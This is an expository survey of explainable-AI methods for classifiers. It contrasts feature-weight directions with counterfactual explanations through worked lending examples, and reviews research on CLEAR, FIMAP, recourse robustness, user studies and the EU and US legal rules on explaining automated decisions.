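The straight line away from Reject never reaches Approve. It adds only 0.37 units of income for every unit of credit history, so the Refer logit rises by 2 while the Approve logit rises by 0.74. Recomputing the direction after each small step doesn't lead to Approve either. As the applicant approaches Refer, the probability of Refer rises, which gives Refer more weight in the average and bends the path further towards it. The path enters Refer at about (0.13, 0.5), and income never rises above 0.23 however long the applicant follows it.

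For this applicant, the direction away from Reject is 70 degrees from the counterfactual step for approval. The whole difference comes from pooling the classes, since using the pairwise margin instead reduces the angle to zero. The gradient of P(Approve) targets the right class but still pools the other two, so it points toward a shorter credit history, which approval does not require.

Even with a pairwise margin, the gradient and the counterfactual step can point in different directions because of the distance measure or curvature. Suppose income and credit history have a correlation of 0.5 and the search uses Mahalanobis distance, which shortens moves that raise both together. The nearest approval is then at (1, 0.5), the corner where all three classes tie. The margin's gradient is still (2, 0), which is 27 degrees from the counterfactual step. In the arch example, which has only two classes,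 curvature puts the gradient at the input 16 degrees from the counterfactual step.

A third class can also lie between the two being compared, as it did for the referred applicant at (0, 1) who asked about approval. The margin's gradient is (2, −2), and following it leads through Reject before reaching Approve at (1, 0). That point is 1.41 from the applicant, while the counterfactual is 1.12 away.

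### Important features that do not change the decision

Researchers have also compared the two kinds of explanation by asking whether the features with the largest weights can change a decision. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) cites two such comparisons with LIME and SHAP, one of them by Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han. In both, the most important features did not always change the decision.

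The second lender shows how this can happen without curvature. An applicant at (1.5, 2.5) has a score of 5. Compared with an average applicant, income contributes 4.5 and credit history 2.5. Resetting income to the average leaves a score of 0.5, and resetting credit history leaves 2.5, so the lender approves the loan in both cases. The lender rejects the applicant only if both are reset. Income has the larger coefficient and contribution, but an above-average income was not necessary for this approval.

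The applicant's income of 1.5 was very nearly sufficient for approval, because at that income the lender approves everyone whose credit history is above −2.5. Necessity and sufficiency are separate properties, and a ranking by weight measures neither. Both also depend on which replacement values are considered. For example, a change in income alone would reverse this approval only if income fell below −0.17.

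### Giving weights to the changes in a counterfactual

A counterfactual lists several changes without showing how much each one contributed to the change in score. Meulemeester and colleagues propose CounterShapley to measure these contributions. It takes an input and an existing counterfactual, makes the changes one at a time in every possible order, and averages each change's effect on the score. The averages add up to the difference in score between the input and the counterfactual. With K changed features, the method needs the scores of all 2^K combinations, which is practical when K is small.

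For a linear score, each feature's importance value is its coefficient multiplied by its change. The second lender's Euclidean counterfactual for an average applicant changes income by 0.6 and credit history by 0.2, so the values are 1.8 and 0.2, or 90% and 10%. The coefficients alone give 75% and 25%. The shares differ because the Euclidean step is already proportional to the coefficients, and multiplying by them again squares the ratio. Importance values calculated from a direction and a counterfactual can therefore be quite different even when the two agree exactly.

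When features interact, the effect of a change can depend on which changes were made before it, so CounterShapley averages over all orders. In the spider example, changing only the legs or only the wings has no effect and changing both has an effect of 1, so each change gets 0.5. A faster version that always makes the most effective change next would give 0 to the first change and 1 to the second. A change can also be needed even though its value is negative. In one wine-quality example, changing one feature lowered the score for the desired class on average, but the prediction did not switch to that class without it.

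Meulemeester and colleagues compared these values with LIME and SHAP on classifiers simple enough to inspect. One was a logistic regression with five features, whose weights ranged in size from 0.34 to 0.78. LIME and SHAP gave every feature a nonzero value in every explanation, but the feature with the smallest weight appeared in only about a quarter of the counterfactuals. The model has two classes and a linear boundary, so this difference must come from the distance criterion. The researchers generated the counterfactuals with NICE, which favours changing few features. A Euclidean search on the same model would have changed all five every time.

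A second classifier, a small decision tree, used only three of the five features. SHAP and CounterShapley gave the other two a value of zero, while LIME gave them small nonzero values in every explanation. Those nonzero values are an error if one reads them as evidence that the tree uses those features. A third test used two features and placed one class inside a circle. LIME gave both features about the same importance everywhere. The counterfactual values were higher for the horizontal feature to the left and right of the centre and for the vertical feature above and below it, which matches the direction of the nearest boundary.

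In most of these experiments, all the methods picked out broadly the same features overall but differed on individual cases, so averaging the values over many inputs can hide the disagreement. Meulemeester and colleagues do not present the experiments as tests of quality, since researchers have no agreed standard for a correct explanation.

### Guessing the boundary from a few counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues tested how much of the nearby boundary a person could work out from DiCE's counterfactuals. In place of people, they used a simple rule that gives any new point the class of the closest known example, with only the original input and up to ten counterfactuals as known examples. They tested the rule on 1,000 random points within each of three distances from the input (0.5, 1 and 2 MADs in the continuous features). LIME's surrogate, fitted to 5,000 samples, classified the same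 points.

On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest distance, the rule had an F1 score of 0.44 for the desired class and LIME had 0.19. The rule also did better on the bail data. On the loan data it scored below LIME in one setting, with ten counterfactuals and the smallest distance, because it missed many points in the desired class. LIME probably missed fewer because it assigned most points to that class. The rule's precision there was still 0.61 against LIME's 0.19, meaning 61% of the points the rule assigned to the desired class belonged there. Scores improved quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough on these data sets.

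A score of 0.44 is low, so the test shows that both explanations left much of the boundary unknown. The closest-example rule is also an odd model of a reader. If the rejected applicant learns that an income just above 1 would lead to approval, the rule places the boundary halfway between the two examples, at 0.5, and wrongly predicts approval for an income of 0.7. A person who knew that this was the nearest counterfactual would place the boundary at 1. The rule would also place it at 1 if the counterfactual had an income of 2, so the test can favour counterfactuals well beyond the boundary. Mothilal and colleagues describe a study with people as the real test and leave it for future work.

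More recent research derives importance from many counterfactuals at once. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use DiCE to generate 50 altered copies that change the class and 50 that do not. For each feature, they estimate how its values are distributed in the two sets and calculate

importance = 1 − (area under the lower curve) / (area under the higher curve)

where the lower and higher curves are taken separately at each value of the feature. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Conti and colleagues report that this measure beats LIME, SHAP and DiCE's own importance scores on two tests. The first checks how much a prediction changes without the top features, and the second how well it holds up with only those features. The experiments cover the numerical features of two medical data sets, and the values varied more between repeated runs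 than DiCE's did. The measure also has no sign, so it cannot show which way to move. Because it considers each feature separately, it could miss features that matter only in combination.

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) uses importance scores from tree-based models to find counterfactuals that prioritize informative features.

### CLEAR: a regression scored by its boundary crossings

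Some methods produce a direction and a counterfactual together. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) introduces CLEAR, which fits a regression near the input and scores the regression by how accurately it predicts where the class changes.

White and d'Avila Garcez draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation should include a generalisation showing how the outcome would vary under different conditions. A counterfactual such as "you would have received the loan with a salary of $35,000" gives a single point without a generalisation, so it does not show, for example, whether years of employment matter only for people with salaries below $34,000. A regression can show this, but it is only useful if it is accurate all the way to the decision boundary.

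For each target class, CLEAR works as follows:

1. Starting from the input, change one feature at a time in small steps until the classifier's decision changes. This gives the true crossing for each feature that has one.
2. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs and query the classifier on them.
3. Select about 200 that are close to the input, balanced across ranges of the predicted probability so that they extend past the boundary.
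4. Fit a regression that must match the classifier's output at the input. It may include squares and products of features.
5. Solve the regression for each crossing and compare the answer with the true one.

In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. With blood pressure held at the patient's value, the regression put the boundary where

0.31·glucose² + 1.73·glucose − 0.04 = 0

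The relevant solution is a glucose value of about 0.025 on the scale used in the regression. The patient's value was 0.537, so the regression predicted that a fall of 0.512 would change the class. The fall actually needed was 0.557, so the prediction was off by 0.045.

White and d'Avila Garcez count a prediction as correct if its error is below 0.25. They tested 100 inputs from each of five data sets and ran LIME's algorithm with 15,000 samples and several kernel widths. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions among crossings within the range of the training data. In the middle column, CLEAR also adds the true crossings to the regression data and gives each ten times the normal weight.

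| Data set | CLEAR | CLEAR with true crossings | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 80 | 26 |
| Irises | 80 | 99.8 | 30 |
| Diabetes | 57 | 77 | 20 |
| Credit default | 39 | 55 | 12 |
| Breast cancer | 54 | 81 | 14 |

The first column is the fairer comparison, because in the second the regression is scored on points used to fit it. In the first column, CLEAR still averages 62%, against 20% for LIME. Part of the advantage comes from the squares and products in CLEAR's regression, but even without them CLEAR did much better than LIME. The balanced sample and the requirement to match the classifier's output at the input also help. On the credit data, LIME's estimate of the probability at the input was off by 0.08 on average, which is enough to shift the predicted crossing considerably.

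One could object that LIME was never designed to predict crossings. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that this is the right test because a satisfactory explanation has to answer what-if questions. Their reply is convincing for anyone who uses the coefficients to plan a change, but less so for someone who only wants to know what influences the probability near the input.

Their results also show that a surrogate can match the classifier at most points around an input, and so score well on the usual measures of fidelity, but still be wrong about the distance to the boundary. On the credit data, LIME's surrogate had an adjusted R² of about 0.7 and classified over 94% of the test inputs correctly, yet it predicted only 12% of the boundary crossings correctly. In one experiment on the income data, CLEAR's regression was not required to match the classifier's output at the input being explained.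 Its adjusted R² was 0.97 and its classification accuracy was 98%, but only 59% of the predicted crossings were correct.

On the income data, raising CLEAR's limit from eight terms to fourteen increased the share of correct predictions from 35% to 80%, but a regression with fourteen terms is hard for most people to read. A run of 100 explanations took 40 to 80 minutes. Each crossing changes only one feature, so a good score does not guarantee that the regression finds the closest point when several features change together.

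### FIMAP: both explanations from one perturbation

FIMAP trains a neural network to produce the step from an input to its counterfactual directly. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues first train a surrogate network to imitate the classifier's decisions, so that they have a differentiable model even if the classifier is a random forest. They then freeze the surrogate and train a second network to output, for any input, a step that should move the surrogate's prediction to the other class. The training penalises the squared length of the step. Adding the step to the input gives a counterfactual, and reversing the step's sign gives feature weights.

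FIMAP was tested on the half-moon data with a random forest of 200 trees. After the change of sign, the average cosine between FIMAP's steps and LIME's coefficients was 0.936 over 2,000 inputs. Excluding the shortest 10% of steps, which belong to inputs near the boundary, raised it to 0.964. LIME took 214 seconds to explain all the inputs. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.013 seconds to explain them all, so its total time is shorter than LIME's when there are more than about 500 inputs to explain.

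This agreement is expected, because two classes, continuous features and a squared Euclidean penalty leave curvature as the main source of difference. It is not strong evidence that either method follows the curve. A cosine of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees, and one moon lies mostly above the other, so a single fixed direction might also have a fairly high average cosine. Laugel and colleagues found that LIME's lines for widely spaced inputs in such data had similar slopes even where the boundary's slopes differed.

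The length of FIMAP's step indicates how close the input is to the boundary, which LIME's coefficients do not. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suggest treating decisions with a short step as less certain.

The link between the direction and the counterfactual weakens when some features are categories. On census income data, FIMAP's surrogate matched the random forest on 88.2% of test cases, and 85.3% of the perturbed inputs received the opposite label. The researchers had to decide how large a change in age is equivalent to a change of occupation, and they chose penalty weights that kept the network from changing too many categories. In one example, the perturbation changes a man's race from Black to white, his age from 36 to 40.5 and his working week from 40 to 42.7 hours, and the predicted income class rises. The researchers conclude that changing race was sufficient, but showing this would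 require changing race alone and querying the classifier again.

### Why no single explanation can always give recourse smoothly

Similar people should presumably get similar explanations, and an explanation meant to provide recourse should lead to a better decision. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for some classifiers, explanations cannot meet both requirements. Their theorem is separate from Günther and colleagues' result on what an explanation reveals about the classifier.

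The theorem assumes that a person can move at most a distance δ from their present input. An explanation provides recourse if it points, at any length, towards an input within that distance where the outcome is good enough. If no such input exists, the explanation may be anything. An explanation method is robust if its output varies continuously with the input. The theorem states that for every δ above zero, and for any reasonable goal that depends only on the classifier's output, there is a continuous model for which no method that returns one number per feature can both provide recourse and be robust.

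For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature, inputs between −1 and 1 are in the unwanted class, and a person can change their input by at most 1.2. At 0.3, the person can reach the right boundary but not the left, which is 1.3 away, so the explanation must be positive. At −0.3, they can reach only the left boundary, so it must be negative. If the explanation varies continuously with the input, it must be zero somewhere between these two points. There it points to neither boundary, even though the person can reach at least one.

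Whether the conflict arises depends on how far a person can move. If the limit is 0.8, people with inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 cannot reach either exit, so the explanation can pass through zero there and still help everyone who can reach one. If the limit is 2 or more, the explanation can point right for everyone in the unwanted class. The theorem shows only that, for each limit, some model produces the conflict. However, Fokkema and colleagues show that the function x² is enough to produce it, and they expect it in most models more complicated than a linear one.

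One example is an automated check of passport-style photographs that accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, darkening or lightening the background would help, but the gradient is zero for every pixel. For one such picture, LIME and SHAP also gave every pixel the same value, which would not have helped the user fix the picture.

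Counterfactuals are covered too, because the difference between the counterfactual and the input is also one number per feature. The nearest counterfactual provides recourse whenever recourse is possible, so it must sometimes change abruptly between nearby inputs. For example, if the unwanted class fills a circle, two people just to the left and right of the centre get counterfactuals on opposite edges. Methods that vary continuously instead fail to provide recourse for some inputs. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives 2x for the function x², so at zero it offers no direction even though moving either way would raise the output.

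Both failures occur in the lending example. For an applicant at (0.49, 0), the nearest way out of Reject is a credit history longer by 0.5, while for one at (0.51, 0) it is an income higher by 0.49, so two almost identical applicants get entirely different advice. The direction away from Reject is nearly the same for both and gives the two features nearly equal weight, but it leads towards the corner at (1, 0.5), about 0.7 away. If these applicants can move only 0.6, they can reach the counterfactuals but not the points to which the direction leads.

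Naming the target class removes the jump here, because both applicants would learn that they need an income of 1 for approval. Fokkema and colleagues prove that with two classes, no constraints and Euclidean distance, the nearest counterfactual changes continuously with the input if the desired region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This condition holds when Approve is one class and everything else is the other, because linear logits make each class's region convex. The region outside Reject is not convex, and a neural network's class regions may not be either.

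Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two requirements conflict, and they consider several ways to reduce the damage. One is to accept jumps at inputs with two equally near counterfactuals. In an unconstrained two-class problem, these inputs have zero total volume, but the jumps affect everyone close to such an input, including the applicants at (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0). Another is to use only models with a unique nearest counterfactual for every input, which they regard as too restrictive.

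They think changing the form of the explanation is more promising. If the model is linear in some more abstract features, the explanation can use those instead. In the example with two exits, the boundary is at x² = 1, so the advice "increase x²" is the same for everyone, although each person still has to choose whether to raise or lower x.

The other possibility is to return a set of directions, as a method that offers several counterfactuals does in practice. Neighbouring inputs can then share most of their options even when the nearest option changes. The applicants at (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) would both learn that a longer credit history leads to Refer and a higher income leads to Approve.

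## Choosing which explanation to give, and to whom

Whether a direction or a counterfactual is more useful depends on what the reader wants to find out and whether they can query the classifier. A developer looking for faults can test any explanation against the classifier. An auditor checking whether the classifier uses a protected feature, such as race, can run such tests only if its owner allows it. A person affected by a decision usually has to trust the explanation and whoever chose it.

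### Developers looking for faults

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but it fails at very large and very small scales, and GPS would be too inaccurate if it ignored general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know where the laws fail. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a local approximation is likewise useful to an expert who knows its limits, but can mislead a lay reader who takes it as an account of how the classifier works.

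They borrow Hesse's distinction between properties of a scientific model that match the thing it represents, properties that do not, and properties for which nobody knows yet. For example, the cubic score from earlier falls as x rises between −1 and 1, as its gradient at 0 predicts, but rises outside that range. A developer who has queried the classifier only between −0.5 and 0.5 knows that the gradient has the right sign there, but not whether it does elsewhere. Testing the surrogate on fresh samples and at several widths shows how far the match extends.

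Within the tested range, a reader can use one set of coefficients to answer many what-if questions, including ones the developer did not anticipate, whereas a counterfactual covers only one. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore describe local linear models as a do-it-yourself kit for explanations.

A direction is a good way to start looking for faults, because it gives a number for every feature and a developer can compute it for thousands of inputs. A large coefficient on something irrelevant, such as the blurriness of a photograph in a smile classifier, is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault, since the feature may be a suppressor that the model uses to remove noise. A counterfactual can then provide a concrete failure to add to the test set, such as a photograph whose predicted class changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" when it is blurred. Counterfactuals can also reveal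 faults that appear only after a large change or a combination of changes, which a gradient at the input would miss.

### Auditors looking for a protected feature

Suppose a third invented lender gives each applicant the score

2·income − group − 1

and approves the loan if the score is positive. Income is standardised, and group is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant in the protected group with an average income scores −2. If the distance counts a change of group as 1, as DiCE does for categorical features, the applicant has two routes to the boundary.

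| Route | Income needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the group, raise income | 1 | 1 |
| Change the group, raise income | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The nearest counterfactual changes only income, although the lender requires members of the protected group to earn half a standard deviation more than everyone else. Changing the group would help the applicant, but it is a larger change under the distance function. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged therefore does not show that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues gave this warning about the white students in their law-school experiment.

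A counterfactual that does change the group is stronger evidence, provided it is the nearest one. If the applicant would also be approved at the counterfactual's income with the original group, that point would be nearer and the search would have returned it, so the change of group must have mattered. This reasoning fails if the search favours variety or doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual. The auditor then has to restore the original group, keep the other changes and query the classifier again.

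The direction shows this lender's policy immediately, because the coefficient of group is −1 for every applicant. It is weaker evidence for other models, because LIME can give small nonzero coefficients to features that the model ignores, and a gradient of zero for one applicant does not imply a gradient of zero for the next. For a feature with only two values, the auditor can change that feature alone for many applicants and record both the score and the decision. With this lender, the change always moves the score by 1, but it reverses the decision only for applicants with incomes between 0.5 and 1. An audit that counted only reversed decisions would underestimate how widely the model uses the feature.

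None of these tests detects a proxy. If the lender replaced group with a score for the applicant's postcode, the protected feature would have no coefficient and no counterfactual could change it. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a warning that explanations can attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected one. The auditor needs data on who lives where, as well as access to the model, to find out whether the postcode score is a proxy for group.

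### People affected by a decision

The case for giving counterfactuals to the public rests partly on how people explain things to each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on a review by Tim Miller of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, often because something unexpected has occurred. They are satisfied with one or two relevant causes and don't expect a complete list. They also explain things in conversation, where the explainer can take account of what the other person already knows.

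Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to contrastive explanations, including counterfactuals. Readers of a counterfactual don't need to know where an approximation stops being accurate, because someone can check the alternative input exactly. But Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations have to be contrastive and thinks that, even if they do, traditional theories could accommodate them.

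Miller's findings give clearer support for naming the target class than for using counterfactuals. The gradient of the margin between Approve and Reject also answers a "why this rather than that" question. A counterfactual that accepts any other class may not, and for the rejected applicant in the original lending example it leads to Refer rather than Approve. For this reader, a counterfactual adds the size of the change needed.

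A correct counterfactual can be useless to the person who receives it. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard relevance as a more pressing concern for contrastive methods than accuracy. For example, the lender that approves applicants when 3·x1 + x2 − 2 is positive might have an applicant with an average income and a credit history of 2.5. If the lender wrongly records the credit history as 0, the model rejects the application. It is true that an income of just over 0.67 would have led to approval, but the applicant's real complaint is about the record, which is missing from this counterfactual. A list of the values the lender used, with each one's contribution, would make the error much easier to find.

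Choosing among true explanations also lets the lender steer the applicant. The lender with the group penalty could truthfully tell every rejected applicant in the protected group that a higher income would have secured the loan, and none of them would learn about the penalty. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an organisation can use its choice of explanation to discourage people from questioning a decision, especially when it aims to build trust. They recommend explanations that let the recipient discuss the reasons and challenge them.

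Offering several counterfactuals makes it more likely that one will be relevant to the applicant. It also lessens the effect of the abrupt changes in advice that the recourse theorem shows are unavoidable for some models. But whoever selects the list can still steer the applicant. A stronger safeguard is to let applicants say which features they can change and ask about alternatives of their own. For example, an applicant would discover this lender's penalty by asking "what if I were not in that group?"

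### What people understand and what they like

Researchers seldom test these claims on people. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any user evaluation. Their own experiment compares counterfactuals with feature importance. The 236 participants estimated house prices from ten features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, with the help of an AI model. Participants received, at random, no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual.

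An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature instead of one value. In the original lending example, the rejected applicant could learn from it that the model approves anyone with an income between 1.1 and 2 and a credit history between 0 and 0.5. The single counterfactual, with an income just above 1, does not show that credit history has an upper limit.

In the first part of the experiment, participants saw the house's features, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. The table compares each group's average error with that of the group without an explanation, after adjusting for gender, education and age. A negative coefficient means a smaller error.

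| Explanation | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior, but the evidence is weak. Only intervals did significantly better than no explanation, and the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Participants could also reduce their error without understanding the model, by moving their answers closer to the AI's prediction. In the second part, which tested understanding more directly, participants had to guess the AI's prediction and no longer saw an explanation. No group did significantly better than another.

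In the third part, participants chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Those who had received intervals chose the AI more often than those without explanations. In a logistic regression, their odds of choosing it were about 54 times as high (coefficient 3.989). The regression fits a separate baseline for each participant, so this figure may partly reflect people who made the same choice nearly every time. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so trusting the AI more helped them here, but it would harm them if the AI were inaccurate.

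How much people like an explanation can differ from how much it helps them. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on several qualities. Feasibility and trust best predicted overall satisfaction, completeness mattered less, and fairness did not emerge as a driver. An applicant could therefore be satisfied with the lender's advice to earn more, which is feasible and easy to believe, without knowing about the group penalty. Similarly, Röber and colleagues note that in earlier studies, single counterfactuals consistently improved people's opinions of an explanation but not always their performance.

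A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between widely used measures of counterfactual quality and users' preferences. The paper proposes that people judge each suggested change by how hard it would be for them, and reject any suggestion that goes beyond their own limit for a feature.

People have also complained about feature importance. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed experts SHAP plots and asked what explanations the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for. Some thought the plots were partly useful, one found them too difficult, and two thought they could mislead. The experts saw some value in the plots for contesting a decision, because a customer would at least know where to inquire further.

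Most of this evidence comes from people who had not been refused anything. Participants in the house-price study had no stake in the price. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares feature-based explanations, sets of three DiCE counterfactuals and other forms of help in a loan experiment, but its participants play the lender and decide which requests to accept. A better test of recourse would give people a rejection and an explanation, let them choose a change, and measure how often that change led to approval.

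### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision made solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that implied very good credit.

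An Austrian court had already found this explanation inadequate. The geometry supports that finding, because equal weights show how sensitive a score is to each feature but not which of the customer's values lowered it or how far she was from approval. The CJEU held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The right to an explanation is meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it.

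In the passage closest to a counterfactual, which concerns profiling of this kind, the CJEU said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual gives this information directly, whereas coefficients give it only if they come with the current score and the threshold and remain accurate up to the boundary. But the judgment does not require counterfactuals, and one alone might not meet its other requirements. For example, the rejected applicant's counterfactual for approval mentions only income, although the model also used credit history. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds that people should be able to understand which of their data were used and how. A list of the data used, together with one or more counterfactuals, would fit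 this wording better than either alone.

Claiming a trade secret does not by itself entitle a company to refuse an explanation. The company must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. According to *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission website, this right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU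 law does not already provide it.

A short list of the features that contributed most fits the phrase "main elements" in Article 86 better than a counterfactual does, although a counterfactual could help to make the list meaningful. Neither describes the system's role in the decision. If the lender's model refers an application to a member of staff, the explanation must also cover what that person saw and decided. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Günther and colleagues apply their negative result on local explanations to Article 86 as well, although Article 86 does not set their strict mathematical standard.

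On its face, the right in Article 86 already applies, although its start date is not entirely clear. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives the same date for Article 86. The amending regulation published by the Council of the EU (2026) then postponed the rules on classifying the annex's systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

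But under another amended article, if a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, this could leave someone refused a loan today without a usable claim under Article 86, even though Article 86 is in force. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates.

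In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the principal reasons. This favours a ranking of features over a counterfactual, because the lender can give a correct reason without stating how much a feature would have to change. Contributions are a more natural basis for the ranking than raw coefficients, which are the same for every applicant if the model is linear. Contributions still depend on the choice of baseline.

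For example, the lender that uses the score 3·x1 + x2 − 2 rejects an applicant with an average income and a credit history of −1.5. Compared with an average applicant, income contributes 0 and credit history −1.5, so the principal reason for the rejection is a short credit history. Compared with an approved applicant at (1, 1), income contributes −3 and credit history −2.5, so the principal reason is low income. The choice of classes can also change the principal reason, as in the three-class example.

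### What to report with either explanation

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend telling affected people the limits of an approximation, the domain it covers and the reason for choosing that domain. The table extends this recommendation to both kinds of explanation.

| Item | Direction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Probability, logit or pairwise margin | Decision, or the score or probability that the search had to reach |
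| Classes compared | Predicted class against one target class or all the others | Target class, or any other class, and the class reached |
| Neighbourhood or distance | Where the approximation is centred, how the samples were drawn and weighted, and any binning | Distance function and limits on which features can change |
| Scale | Units, and the baseline if the numbers are contributions | Units and the weight given to each feature |
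| Check results | Fidelity on new samples, stability across runs and widths, and where the class changes along the direction | Class returned by a fresh query, and whether the search proved that no closer answer exists |

For the rejected applicant at (0, 0), a complete report of the direction could read: "The coefficients are 2 for income and 0 for credit history, with both features measured in standard deviations. They describe the Approve logit minus the Reject logit, which is linear, so they hold for every applicant. Raising income alone by just over 1.00 standard deviations leads to approval."

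The report of the counterfactual could read: "The model would have approved an application with an income of 1.01 and the same credit history, and we confirmed this by querying it. No approved point is closer than 1.00 standard deviations in straight-line distance when both features can change. The model also uses credit history, and a longer one could lead to referral instead of approval. This result may change if we retrain the model."
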